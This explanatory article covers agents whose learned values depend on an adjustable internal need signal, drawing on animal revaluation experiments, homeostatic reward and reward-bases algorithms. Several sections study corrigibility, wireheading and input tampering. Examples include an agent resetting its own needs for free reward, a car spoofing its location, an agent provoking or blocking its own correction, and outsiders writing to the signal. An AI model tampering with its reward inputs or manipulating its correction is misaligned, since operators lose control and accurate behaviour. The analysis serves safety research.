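# Values that depend on an adjustable internal signal: easier correction or easier tampering?

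## What does it mean for an agent's values to depend on an internal signal?

Need-conditioned values are learned values that take an internal variable, such as hunger or battery level, as an input, so they change when that variable changes. Animals have such values: a dog values a bowl of water more when it is thirsty than when it has just drunk, without having to learn anything new. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers want to build agents with the same property, hoping that people could correct an agent while it runs by adjusting the variable. But the agent or an attacker might be able to adjust it too.

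### Rewards, policies and values

The setting is reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act on its environment. At each step the agent observes something, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, defines the agent's aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The value function, usually written V(s), gives that expected sum from state s onward, where a state is a description of the agent's situation. Later rewards normally count for less. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 now.

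Reward and value can favour different moves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives an example in which every move on a small map carries a penalty and the aim is to reach the goal with the lowest total. From the starting point, one move has a penalty of 5 and leads to a spot from which the rest of the trip adds 17, for a total of 22. Another has a penalty of 8, but the rest of the trip adds only 10, for a total of 18. An agent that looked only at the immediate penalty would choose the first move. An agent with an accurate value for each spot would choose the better second move without planning the whole route again.

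### Adding a need signal

Now suppose the agent's current condition, represented by an internal variable x called the need signal, sets how much each kind of outcome is worth to the agent. The value function then becomes V(s, x), the value of being in situation s while in condition x.

The best-developed version of this idea comes from theories of how bodies keep themselves stable. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent whose state combines an external part (where it is, what is around it) with an internal part (hydration, temperature, energy). Each internal variable has a set point, its best level, and a need is a deviation from the set point. The drive is a single number for how far all the needs together are from their set points; in the simplest case it is the ordinary straight-line distance. Homeostatic reward is then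 the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r = d(H_t) − d(H_{t+1})

where H_t is the internal state at time t and d is the drive. A meal brings a hungry agent closer to its set point, so the reward is positive. The same meal takes a full agent past its set point, and the reward is negative.

A trained network can show this kind of dependence. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent that had learned to play Crafter, a simplified 2D game similar to Minecraft in which the player must keep up food, water and energy or lose health. They froze the network and edited single items in recorded situations: whether water was nearby, the agent's own water level, and its health. Then they compared the network's value estimates. They expected nearby water to add the most value when the agent's water was at 0 and its health at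 2 out of 9, and less when either or both were at 9. The estimates followed this pattern in 82.25% of the situations for water and 83.24% for food.

Crafter gives the agent 1 point for each first-time achievement and 0.1 for each point of health gained, and subtracts 0.1 for each point lost. The current water level is not part of this reward, but it affects the value estimate because low water predicts that the agent will soon lose health. With a homeostatic reward, the reward itself depends on the internal level. Editing the water reading in Crafter would give the agent a false picture of its future, whereas editing a homeostatic agent's need signal would also change what counts as reward.

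### An illustration: the robot at the junction

Suppose a warehouse robot at a junction has learned from experience that going left brings 10 units of delivery and 1 unit of charging, while going right brings 2 units of delivery and 8 of charging. The better direction depends on the robot's need weights, which are the numbers the need signal uses to scale the value of each kind of outcome. The robot multiplies each amount by its weight, adds the results for each direction, and takes the direction with the larger total.

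| Delivery weight | Charging weight | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 3.2 | left |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | left |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | right |

If the two weights always sum to 1, the choice flips when the charging weight passes 8/15, or about 0.53. The four learned amounts (10, 1, 2 and 8) are the same in every row, but the worth of what the robot already knows about changes. Psychologists who study animals call this revaluation.

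To make an ordinary robot prefer the charging side, an engineer would retrain it by changing its reward function and letting it practise until its policy adapted. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes an agent's internal state, which changes at every step, from the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), which a learning algorithm changes more slowly. The need signal is part of the internal state, so changing it takes one step and doesn't alter the parameters. Changing it back restores the old preference just as fast. An agent is redirectable at run time if people can give it different values this way while it operates, without retraining. This works only if the agent has learned values that respond sensibly to x. A standard value function doesn't respond this way because it is trained for one fixed reward.

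We can describe the robot as having changing values or as having one fixed set of values that refers to its battery, and the choice is largely a matter of bookkeeping. Beren Millidge, who writes on neuroscience and machine learning, concedes in a footnote to the essay *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) that one can always rewrite a reward that shifts with the body's state as a fixed reward over situation and body state together. Millidge's objection to doing so is practical, since the combined function is much harder to compute with. A commenter on a later Millidge essay made the same point by comparing two gamblers. One plays three slot machines whose odds change now and then without warning. The other plays three machines with constant odds that give out food, friendship or rest, but this player's bodily needs change now and then without the player feeling it. Both gamblers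 have the same problem, and an indicator showing the current odds or needs would help them.

Counting x as part of the state matters, though, because the agent's actions might then alter x, just as they might alter a door or a box.

### Corrigibility, wireheading and input tampering

A corrigible agent accepts correction or shutdown without resisting it, causing it or manipulating those who decide on it. A learner driver in a car with dual controls is corrigible if she lets the instructor's brake work, does not disconnect it before the lesson, does not talk the instructor out of using it, and does not steer toward a hedge to make the instructor brake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, also requires that the agent tend to repair its safety measures when they break, or at least report the fault, and that it build new agents only if those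 are corrigible too.

The ban on causing one's own correction may look odd. Soares and colleagues included it because an agent that scores better when shut down might do harm on purpose, so that its programmers press the button. Not everyone keeps the ban. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. For agents with an adjustable need signal there is a good reason to keep it: an agent that can provoke its operator into moving the signal has found a roundabout way of moving the signal itself. (The operator is the person or body entitled to correct the agent.)

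*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a definition that is easier to test. Suppose an agent's goal were guaranteed to survive any update sent through the designated channels. If that guarantee would change which actions are best for the agent, the goal is not corrigible, because the prospect of an update was already affecting what the agent did. If the warehouse robot's goal is corrigible, its best route should be the same whether the supervisor's dial works or is secretly disconnected. Because the definition covers only designated channels, it does not require the agent to accept new values from a stranger who has found the right port.

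Wireheading means gaining reward by interfering with the reward process instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. An everyday example is a drug that makes people feel they have succeeded when they haven't. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions such drugs alongside a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. The rats kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

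Input tampering is narrower, because the agent leaves the reward function unchanged and alters only the information it takes as input. A child who holds the thermometer against a lamp to get a day off school leaves the family rule that a fever means staying home intact, but causes it to be applied to a false reading. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its satellite-navigation receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. A homeostatic reward function takes the need signal as input, so an agent that resets the signal without meeting the need is tampering with an input.

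Some authors reserve "wireheading" for tampering with the reward function itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, applies the word to an agent that resets its own needs, and also classes that act as input tampering. On this broader usage, input tampering is one way to wirehead. Metoyer distinguishes both from what he calls farming, where an agent exploits a reward cycle in the world, for instance by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up relieves a need. A farming agent's need signal is still accurate by the designer's rules, and the fault lies in what the designer chose to count as relief.

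The same act can also be both a failure of corrigibility and a form of tampering. Everitt and colleagues, for example, count an agent that blocks updates to its reward function as tampering with it.

### Reporting a need, setting a weight, resetting oneself

The robot's charging weight is a single number, and a good deal depends on what is able to move it.

The signal may depend on a need. For example, a gauge measures a robot's battery, and the weight the robot gives to charging rises as the battery drains. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a similar design, in which each agent has a motivational signal that adjusts its learning and decisions to its internal state, by analogy with how a body turns low energy reserves into motivation. The robot can influence this kind of signal only by changing the need itself, so it has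 to charge to lower the weight on charging. The signal can also be wrong, because it may not match the battery's actual charge.

An operator may set the weight instead. Suppose a supervisor wants the floor clear for an inspection and turns the charging weight up to 0.8 on a robot with a nearly full battery. The robot goes right. Nothing about the battery has to justify the number, because the weight is now an instruction. Its legitimacy depends on whether it came from someone with the authority to give it.

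An agent may also be able to set the weight directly. Metoyer deliberately built such an agent. It moves through small grid worlds with keys and doors, and it has three needs (to see new views, to pick things up, and to open doors), each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Its policy and value function both take the three numbers as input. The drive is the sum of their squares, so it starts at 0.75. One extra action sets all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode immediately gives a reward of 0.75, even though the agent hasn't moved a key or opened a door.

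These arrangements are easy to confuse because in each one the agent's policy receives a number with no record of how it was set. They also overlap in practice. In a grid world that Everitt and colleagues use as a running example, the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and two parameters, each either −1 or +1, determine what a rock and a diamond are worth. When the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters take the values the user intends. When the agent steps on a parameter's own tile, that parameter flips. Both the user and the agent can therefore control the parameters, and their values depend on where the agent goes. Similarly, a battery gauge stops being only a report once the robot can write to the memory that stores the reading.

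### Where the proposal comes from

Two writers brought the animal evidence into AI safety. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Steven Byrnes discussed an experiment with rats that had never lacked salt. The rats began seeking out a cue for disgustingly salty water as soon as injections made their bodies crave sodium. Byrnes asked how a genome installs a goal ("when short of salt, find salt") in a brain that learns most of what it knows, and doubted that any standard machine-learning algorithm would do what the rats did. Byrnes has since marked the post as deprecated, citing "lots of mistakes and confusions", and directs readers to a 2024 replacement.

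Hunger and satiety change what a person wants several times a day. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* (Millidge, 2023) attributes most of this change to fairly simple control loops in the hypothalamus, a small, ancient region at the base of the brain. Millidge took this as proof that learned values can be steered from outside the system that learned them, and suggested that engineers could steer an artificial agent's values as the hypothalamus steers an animal's.

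One reader of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* was less excited, replying that an agent that flexibly pursues whatever goal it is given is fine "as long as you're in control of that agent". The warehouse robot shows why this condition matters. A charging weight of 0.6 sends it to the right whether the number came from a flat battery, the supervisor, a thief who wants the aisle empty, or the robot's own software. Anyone who can write to the signal can redirect the agent, so the case for building such agents depends on who has that access and whether the agent would have any reason to take it.

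## What do animals show about changing values through the body's state?

For decades, experimenters have changed animals' values by altering the animals' bodily state. A new bodily need can immediately reverse the value of a learned cue, but many learned actions keep their old value until the animal has experienced the outcome in its new state. Animals also act on needs that experimenters have faked.

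### The lever that predicted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where metal levers slid out of the walls. One lever came out with a sound, followed by a squirt of 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and rats usually won't drink it. A lever on the opposite wall came out with a different sound, followed by a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever was followed by nothing.

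The salt and sugar levers were Pavlovian cues, meaning they predicted an outcome whatever the rat did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs, deoxycorticosterone and furosemide, which produced a strong appetite for salt by the next day. The rats had never been short of salt before. In the test the levers appeared without any squirts, so the rats could not find out that salt now tasted good. They approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out.

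The rats found the sugar lever as attractive as before and still ignored the third lever. Their interest in both should have grown if the drugs had simply made them more excitable or keener on levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have made the rats readier to treat a piece of metal as attractive, but this can't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

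Later that day the researchers brought back the squirts of salt. The rats responded with the tongue movements and paw licking that sugar normally produces. The lever had already gained its new value before they tasted the salt again, and their attraction to it didn't grow any further.

After five days with free access to salt, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test. Their avoidance may have returned only partly because the squirts at the end of the test day had tasted good and the rats had learned from them. The experiment can't separate this explanation from an incomplete recovery of the body's salt balance. But if learning was the cause, an artificial agent that keeps learning while its need signal is altered may also not return to its old values when the signal is restored.

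A rat that runs short of sodium releases hormones that act on its brain and create an appetite for salt. Robinson and Berridge chose their two drugs to mimic the resulting brain signals. The experiment shows both redirection, because the rats' values changed without retraining, and forgery, because the researchers created the need. The forgery was only partial, because one of the drugs, furosemide, is a diuretic that makes the body lose sodium, so the rats also had some real shortage.

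In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied what happens in the brain when salt changes from bad to good. They recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical closely involved in reward and motivation. Rats normally stopped licking when salty water replaced sugar water, and the activity of these neurons fell below baseline. A day after an injection of furosemide, the rats licked eagerly for salt, and the neurons responded more strongly to it than to sugar. But when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas these neurons connect to, the rats' appetite for salt did not change. The researchers concluded that dopamine neurons detect the switch but that it must arise somewhere else.

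Ordinary food can lose value just as quickly. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, let rats eat until they were full and then presented a cue that had predicted food. The cue now caused less dopamine release, even though the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together since becoming full.

### Thirsty rats and sugar water

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, psychologists who study how animals choose their actions, found a very different pattern. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats thirsty instead of hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats used the lever and the chain about equally, even though a thirsty rat should prefer the lever, which had given sugar water.

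Another group of rats had earlier spent some sessions thirsty in a cage with no lever or chain, where they occasionally received sugar water and pellets. In the test, these rats pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Psychologists call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to experience an outcome in a particular state before that state changes how hard it will work for that outcome.

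Salt is not automatically an exception to this rule. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier studies in which rats with a new salt appetite did not perform actions that had previously brought them salt until they tasted it again. But they also cite studies in which a new salt appetite increased how often rats pressed a lever they associated with salt, so the evidence on actions is mixed.

Even hunger may need some experience before it leads an animal to seek food. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe experiments in which rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had previously eaten while hungry. The experimenters found evidence of the same for thirst. A need signal can therefore be accurate but have little effect on behaviour if the animal hasn't learned what would satisfy the need.

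Experience with a similar outcome is sometimes enough. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats favoured the lever straight away. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result, and suggested the reason was that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had been drinking when thirsty all their lives.

In one of Balleine's early experiments, rats pressed a lever to get access to food and then had to push open a flap to reach it, which happened to give two actions to measure. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In the same animal and the same session, flap opening followed the rat's current hunger, but lever pressing didn't.

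The obvious difference is that opening the flap comes immediately before eating. The smell of food behind the flap might also have helped. But a later experiment tested the effect of an action's distance from the outcome more systematically. It again found that experience in the new state mattered little for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones.

### Why did one lever change and not the other?

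Steven Byrnes, whose discussion of the salt experiment helped bring it into AI safety, explains the contrast by dividing the brain into a part that learns and a part that the genome largely fixes. The second part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that make salt desirable when the body lacks it. On this account, a change in the body's state can alter what an animal wants through two pathways.

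One way the body's state can change an animal's values is through a learned estimate of how good a situation is. Feelings such as thirst feed into this estimate, but thirst can adjust it sensibly only if the animal has learned from experience how thirst matters. The rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty had that experience.

The other pathway uses more specific predictions, for example that a strong taste of salt is coming. The fixed circuits respond to such a prediction according to what the body currently needs. The rat doesn't need to have tasted salt while short of it, because the prediction stays the same and only the response changes. Byrnes thinks the salt lever probably worked this way. The warehouse robot at the junction also works this way, since its need weights can change while its learned amounts stay the same.

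Byrnes proposes that these specific predictions fade quickly with a delay, a distraction or an extra step before the outcome, while the general estimate of value extends to much earlier events. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as the lever withdrew. The thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to the drink and open a flap.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty, and watermelon still appealed to him as it had before, so he set off to find more. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

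A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague seems to count against this explanation, because rats with a new salt appetite changed how much they pressed a lever even though they had to walk to the drink afterwards. One door led to salt water and another to plain water. For some rats, the lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. Both groups pressed equally, although the first group should have pressed more if the rats were pressing because they expected the lever to bring salt.

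Byrnes thinks that being in the cage had come to predict salt, which made the rats eager to do something, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. If so, the new need energised the rats without directing them to the action that would meet it. An operator who adjusted an agent's need signal and saw a burst of new activity could wrongly think that the agent had understood the correction.

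The salt lever result is also open to some doubt. Byrnes admits that laboratory rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food. They could have learned from this a general rule that salt is good when they are short of it, and the first pathway would then explain the result.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt result with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how good a cue or action has turned out to be, but not what the outcome was. A model-based learner represents what leads to what, so it can recalculate values when circumstances change. Every squirt of salt had been disgusting, so a stored value for the lever could only have been negative. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats had learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and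 that they valued that taste according to their state when the lever reappeared.

Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for how the brain gets from the identity of an outcome to a value it has never experienced. But the process may not require very sophisticated machinery. They cite an experiment in which rats without a neocortex, the outer part of the brain that supports much of its more complex processing, still revalued what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite.

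Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal that may explain why an animal has to taste sugar water in a new bodily state before its lever pressing changes. Under this proposal, the brain has both a model-based estimate and a stored value, and follows whichever is more certain. The model-based estimate is uncertain in an unfamiliar state, so the animal relies on the stored value until it tastes the sugar water. A Pavlovian cue may be easier to revalue because the animal doesn't also have to work out whether its own action will produce the outcome.

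A cue's appeal doesn't always change at once either. When food loses its value, a cue that directly predicted the food quickly loses its appeal, but a cue that predicted only the first cue loses less. After very long training, an animal may keep seeking food it no longer wants. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can make the prediction less specific, so that the animal expects "something tasty" rather than a particular food. Making that food worthless then has little effect on the expectation.

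The two accounts differ mainly in where they place the boundary. Byrnes emphasises distance to the outcome, while Dayan and Berridge give more weight to the difference between cues and actions. The flap experiment favours distance, because opening a flap is an action and it changed without new experience. Both accounts require the animal to predict what is coming as well as how good it has been. Dayan and Berridge also accept that revaluation weakens with distance.

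A change in the body's state can therefore change the value of some learned actions instantly, but not all of them. An artificial agent that predicts how much of each kind of outcome its actions will produce can change its choices as soon as its need weights change. If it has stored only the overall values of long chains of actions, calculated with the old weights, it may keep acting as before, like the full rats that kept pressing for food they didn't collect.

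### Forging hunger in the brain

The salt experiment mixed imitated signals with a real shortage. A cleaner test creates a need signal in an animal that lacks nothing. This can be done with AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when the body is short of energy. Researchers make these neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on by shining a laser through a fibre in the brain.

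In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), researchers activated only about 800 AGRP neurons in mice. The mice began eating voraciously within minutes, without any training. The stimulation made them eat rather than drink.

Normally these neurons fall quiet within seconds when a mouse sees or smells food, often before the first bite. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) investigated how the neurons could drive eating if they were silent during the meal. They stimulated the neurons in well-fed mice for an hour and provided food only after turning off the laser. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food, even in the first trial. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in an hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams.

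The effect was still strong when the researchers waited 30 minutes between turning off the laser and providing food. By contrast, stimulating a group of thirst neurons made mice drink intensely while the laser was on, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking. So the influence of a need signal may end as soon as the signal is turned off or last for a while, depending on how the rest of the system responds to it.

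Artificially induced hunger also affects trained actions. Chen and colleagues taught mice to press a lever for food, then stimulated their AgRP neurons for an hour while they were well fed. Afterwards, the mice pressed the food lever 223 times on average and an inactive lever 28 times. In *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, mice learned to lick for liquid food while mildly short of food, then had unlimited food for at least five days. Stimulating their AgRP neurons made them lick and eat more. This result fits with incentive learning, because these mice had already eaten the food while hungry.

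A forged signal can also exceed the natural range. According to *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat*, stimulating AgRP neurons while mice eat can make them eat more than natural hunger does. Eating normally quiets these neurons, but it doesn't stop the laser from stimulating them.

The hunger signal makes food more valuable, but not every reward. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, measured dopamine release in mice while activating their AgRP neurons. Activation alone did not raise the overall level of dopamine release, but it greatly increased the release when food appeared. It reduced the response to cocaine. The response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience of it, so the signal had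 its full effect only when the mice knew the food.

Artificially induced hunger can have lasting effects on learned values. Chen and colleagues gave well-fed mice a new kind of pellet, and they ate little of it. After a single session in which stimulation came before the pellets, the mice ate far more of them, and they continued to do so on later days without stimulation. The extra appetite disappeared after the mice had the pellets in their home cage overnight. In another experiment, pairing stimulation with the less preferred of two flavours made mice prefer it. These results make the partial recovery in the salt experiment less surprising, because they show that what an animal learns during a temporary need can persist after the need has passed.

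### Mice that worked to be hungrier

Mice can learn to switch on their own need signal. Chen and colleagues gave well-fed mice a lever that activated their AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time. The mice had food available during three nights of training, and they learned to press the lever. They alternated between bouts of pressing and eating, and ate about 1.5 grams in a session, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever did nothing.

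The researchers then took the food away, and the mice still pressed. To test whether the stimulation felt good in itself, the researchers trained other mice with the same lever but no food. These mice hardly pressed. The first group had apparently learned to value the stimulation because it had made food more rewarding during training.

This is a problem for the simplest version of homeostatic reward, in which reward is a fall in drive. It predicts that animals will work to switch hunger off, and that raising hunger will be as punishing as relieving it later is rewarding. But when Chen and colleagues gave mice a lever that stopped the stimulation, the mice didn't press it. One possible reason is that the effects of the stimulation last for tens of minutes, so stopping it may bring little immediate relief.

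Other evidence fits the homeostatic theory better. Mice avoid things that activate their AgRP neurons and come to prefer flavours and places they associate with silencing those neurons. Bacharach and colleagues argue that these findings are compatible with the lever pressing because hunger is unpleasant but also makes eating much more rewarding. On this view, a mouse will seek or avoid hunger depending on whether it has learned to expect a meal.

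Stimulating the brain's reward areas is different because the stimulation itself can be enough to keep an animal working. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner studied rats with electrodes in their brains, and the rats kept pressing a lever for stimulation with no food or drink involved. Newer techniques let researchers target particular cells, and Dayan and Berridge cite several studies in which animals readily learned actions that activated their dopamine neurons.

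An animal that stimulates its reward areas bypasses its needs altogether. A well-fed mouse that stimulates its hunger neurons still has to eat to get the benefit, so its behaviour remains tied to food, but no longer to its body's need for energy. This is also a failure for a designer who wants the need signal to keep an agent's behaviour in line with its actual condition.

### People who choose to be less hungry

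People sometimes deliberately change their own needs. GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide imitate a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Someone who takes one to lose weight normally knows it will make them want less food, and takes it for that reason.

These drugs act partly on the same hunger neurons. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, researchers gave a drug of this type to mice that had not eaten for five hours. The drug made them eat less, and stimulating their AgRP neurons with light partly restored their eating. This suggests that the drug reduces appetite partly by quietening these neurons, although the researchers caution that the stimulation might increase eating by a separate route.

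Judged only by its effect on the signal, taking a GLP-1 drug looks like input tampering, because the body receives a sign of a meal it hasn't eaten. But it would be odd to call this wireheading, since the person wants to be healthier or lighter, not to get the feeling of a good meal without eating one. They have decided that their appetite is getting in the way of that goal.

That reason comes from values that don't rise and fall with hunger. The person held them before the first dose and can use them afterwards to decide whether the drug was a good idea. An artificial agent might have no such values. If its need signal scaled everything it cared about, the agent could judge a proposed change only by its current need weights.

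## How can an agent's values change without retraining?

An agent's values can change without retraining if it predicts each kind of outcome separately and applies its need weights only when it chooses an action. Most reinforcement learning agents instead learn a single number for each situation that already includes the weights used in training.

### Why an ordinary value function can't follow a new reward

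The standard way to learn values is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects its predictions after every step. The error in a prediction is

δ = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r(s) is the reward in the current situation s, V(s′) is the predicted value of the next situation, and γ is the discount factor. If things turn out better than V(s) predicted, the error is positive and the agent raises V(s) by a small fraction of it. Over many steps, V(s) settles at the expected sum of discounted rewards.

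Suppose the warehouse robot learned this way while each unit of delivery was worth 1 and each unit of charging was worth 0.2. Going left brings 10 units of delivery and 1 of charging, so the value of going left settles at 10.2. Going right brings 2 units of delivery and 8 of charging, for a value of 3.6. The robot keeps only these totals. A value of 10.2 could also have come from 51 units of charging and no deliveries, so when charging becomes more important, the robot can't work out which total should rise. It will keep turning left until it has made enough trips under the new reward to relearn both totals. A neural network has the same problem if it outputs only the total.

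### Feeding the need signal into the network

One solution is to make the need signal x an input, so that the network learns V(s, x) instead of V(s). *Neural networks with motivation* (2019) describes a network that receives the agent's situation and four motivation levels. The reward at each step is a sum in which each kind of reward is multiplied by the current motivation for it. In one task, the agent moved between rooms, and entering a room reset the motivation for that room to zero. Because the motivation levels were inputs, the network could learn when each room was worth visiting. The same method produced a network with a "smoking addiction" when the researchers allowed the motivation to smoke to rise higher during training.

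This method's weakness is that the network learns how needs affect value only from examples. If the robot trained with charging weights between 0.1 and 0.5, it had no examples with a weight of 0.8. The network will still output a number for 0.8, which may be sensible if the pattern it learned extends that far.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) object in *Reward Bases* that such an agent has to learn from data that food is worth more to a hungry animal, which its designer already knows. It also has many more situations to learn about, because each place counts as a different situation when the agent is hungry, thirsty and so on. And it may fail where the rats in the salt experiment succeeded, because a network in their position would have had no examples of salt being good.

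Engineers reduce the problem by training on a wide range of weights. In this method, called preference-conditioned reinforcement learning, the weights usually represent a user's priorities instead of a body's needs. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), both the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates values receive the weights. A comparison agent doesn't receive the weights, so it can learn only one compromise policy, the one that does best on average across all the priorities a user might have. *PCHC* (2026) applies the same approach to humanoid robots, with weights that sum to 1 and a separate value estimate for each objective.

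### Scaling the value of a cue

The rats must have relied on something other than examples. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) proposes that the brain changes how strongly a cue attracts the animal without changing the cue's learned value. The paper calls this attraction incentive salience, or "wanting".

In this model, the body's current state sets a factor κ (kappa), which adjusts the cue's learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue. When κ is 1, the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning. The cue becomes less attractive when κ is below 1, as when the animal is full, and more attractive when κ is above 1, as when it is hungry. κ does not overwrite the learned value, so the cue regains its old attraction when κ returns to its earlier level.

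Zhang and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain addiction. They suggest that repeated drug use can raise κ for a long time, so that a cue for the drug attracts people even when they know they won't enjoy the drug much. A signal of this kind can therefore make an agent pursue something that it doesn't predict will be good.

Multiplying by κ works when a reward becomes more or less desirable, but not when something disgusting becomes attractive. In one of the model's simulations, the learned value of a cue for very salty water approaches −1.3. Because κ is always positive, multiplying by it leaves this value negative. For these cases, Zhang and colleagues instead add the logarithm of κ to the learned value. With natural logarithms, the salt cue becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 3.7.

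Allowing κ to be negative would also change the sign, but it would put the options in the wrong order. Suppose moderately salty water is worth −0.5 to a rat and very salty water is worth −1. Multiplying both by −1 makes the very salty water worth more, but real rats that lacked sodium still preferred the moderately salty water.

*A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) showed that the second formula is unnecessary if a drink has several attributes, each with its own κ. In the paper's example, moderately salty water provides 0.5 units of useful salt and does no harm. Very salty water provides 1 unit of useful salt but also does 1 unit of harm, because it could raise blood salt too much. The weight on harm stays at 2, while the weight on useful salt changes with the rat's condition.

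| Rat's condition | Weight on useful salt | Value of moderately salty water | Value of very salty water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has too much salt | −1 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Short of salt | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Very short of salt | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The very salty water becomes attractive in the last row but never more attractive than the moderate one. Smith and Read chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them in rats. But the example shows that an agent can sensibly reverse its view of an outcome if it keeps the outcome's attributes separate and weights each one.

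### Reward bases

Beren Millidge, whose essays suggested steering artificial agents as the hypothalamus steers animals, has also helped to develop an algorithm that could do it. In the reward bases model, the agent learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as food or water. Each one learns by the temporal-difference rule from its own reward only:

δ_i = r_i(s) + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s)

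When the agent has to choose, it multiplies each V_i by the current need weight m_i and adds the results. This gives the right answer because of a short piece of algebra. If the total reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards, then

V(s) = E[Σ m_i r_i(s) + γ Σ m_i r_i(s′) + γ² Σ m_i r_i(s″) + …]

= Σ m_i E[r_i(s) + γ r_i(s′) + γ² r_i(s″) + …]

= Σ m_i V_i(s)

where E is the expected value and Σ adds up the kinds of reward. The second line only regroups the terms of the first, by collecting everything to do with food, then everything to do with water. So for a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their values.

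The robot at the junction can now store four amounts instead of two totals.

| Direction | Delivery | Charging | Value with weights 1 and 0.2 | Value with weights 0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 1 | 10.2 | 3.0 |
| Right | 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

Swapping the weights makes the robot turn right instead of left without further learning. The choice depends only on the ratio of the weights, and it flips when the charging weight is more than 8/7 of the delivery weight.

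Moving the weights outside the sum over all future steps assumes that they stay constant. But a robot that charges now will need less charge later. The calculation therefore gives the value of each direction as if the robot's present needs would last, which affects whether the robot would have any reason to influence those needs.

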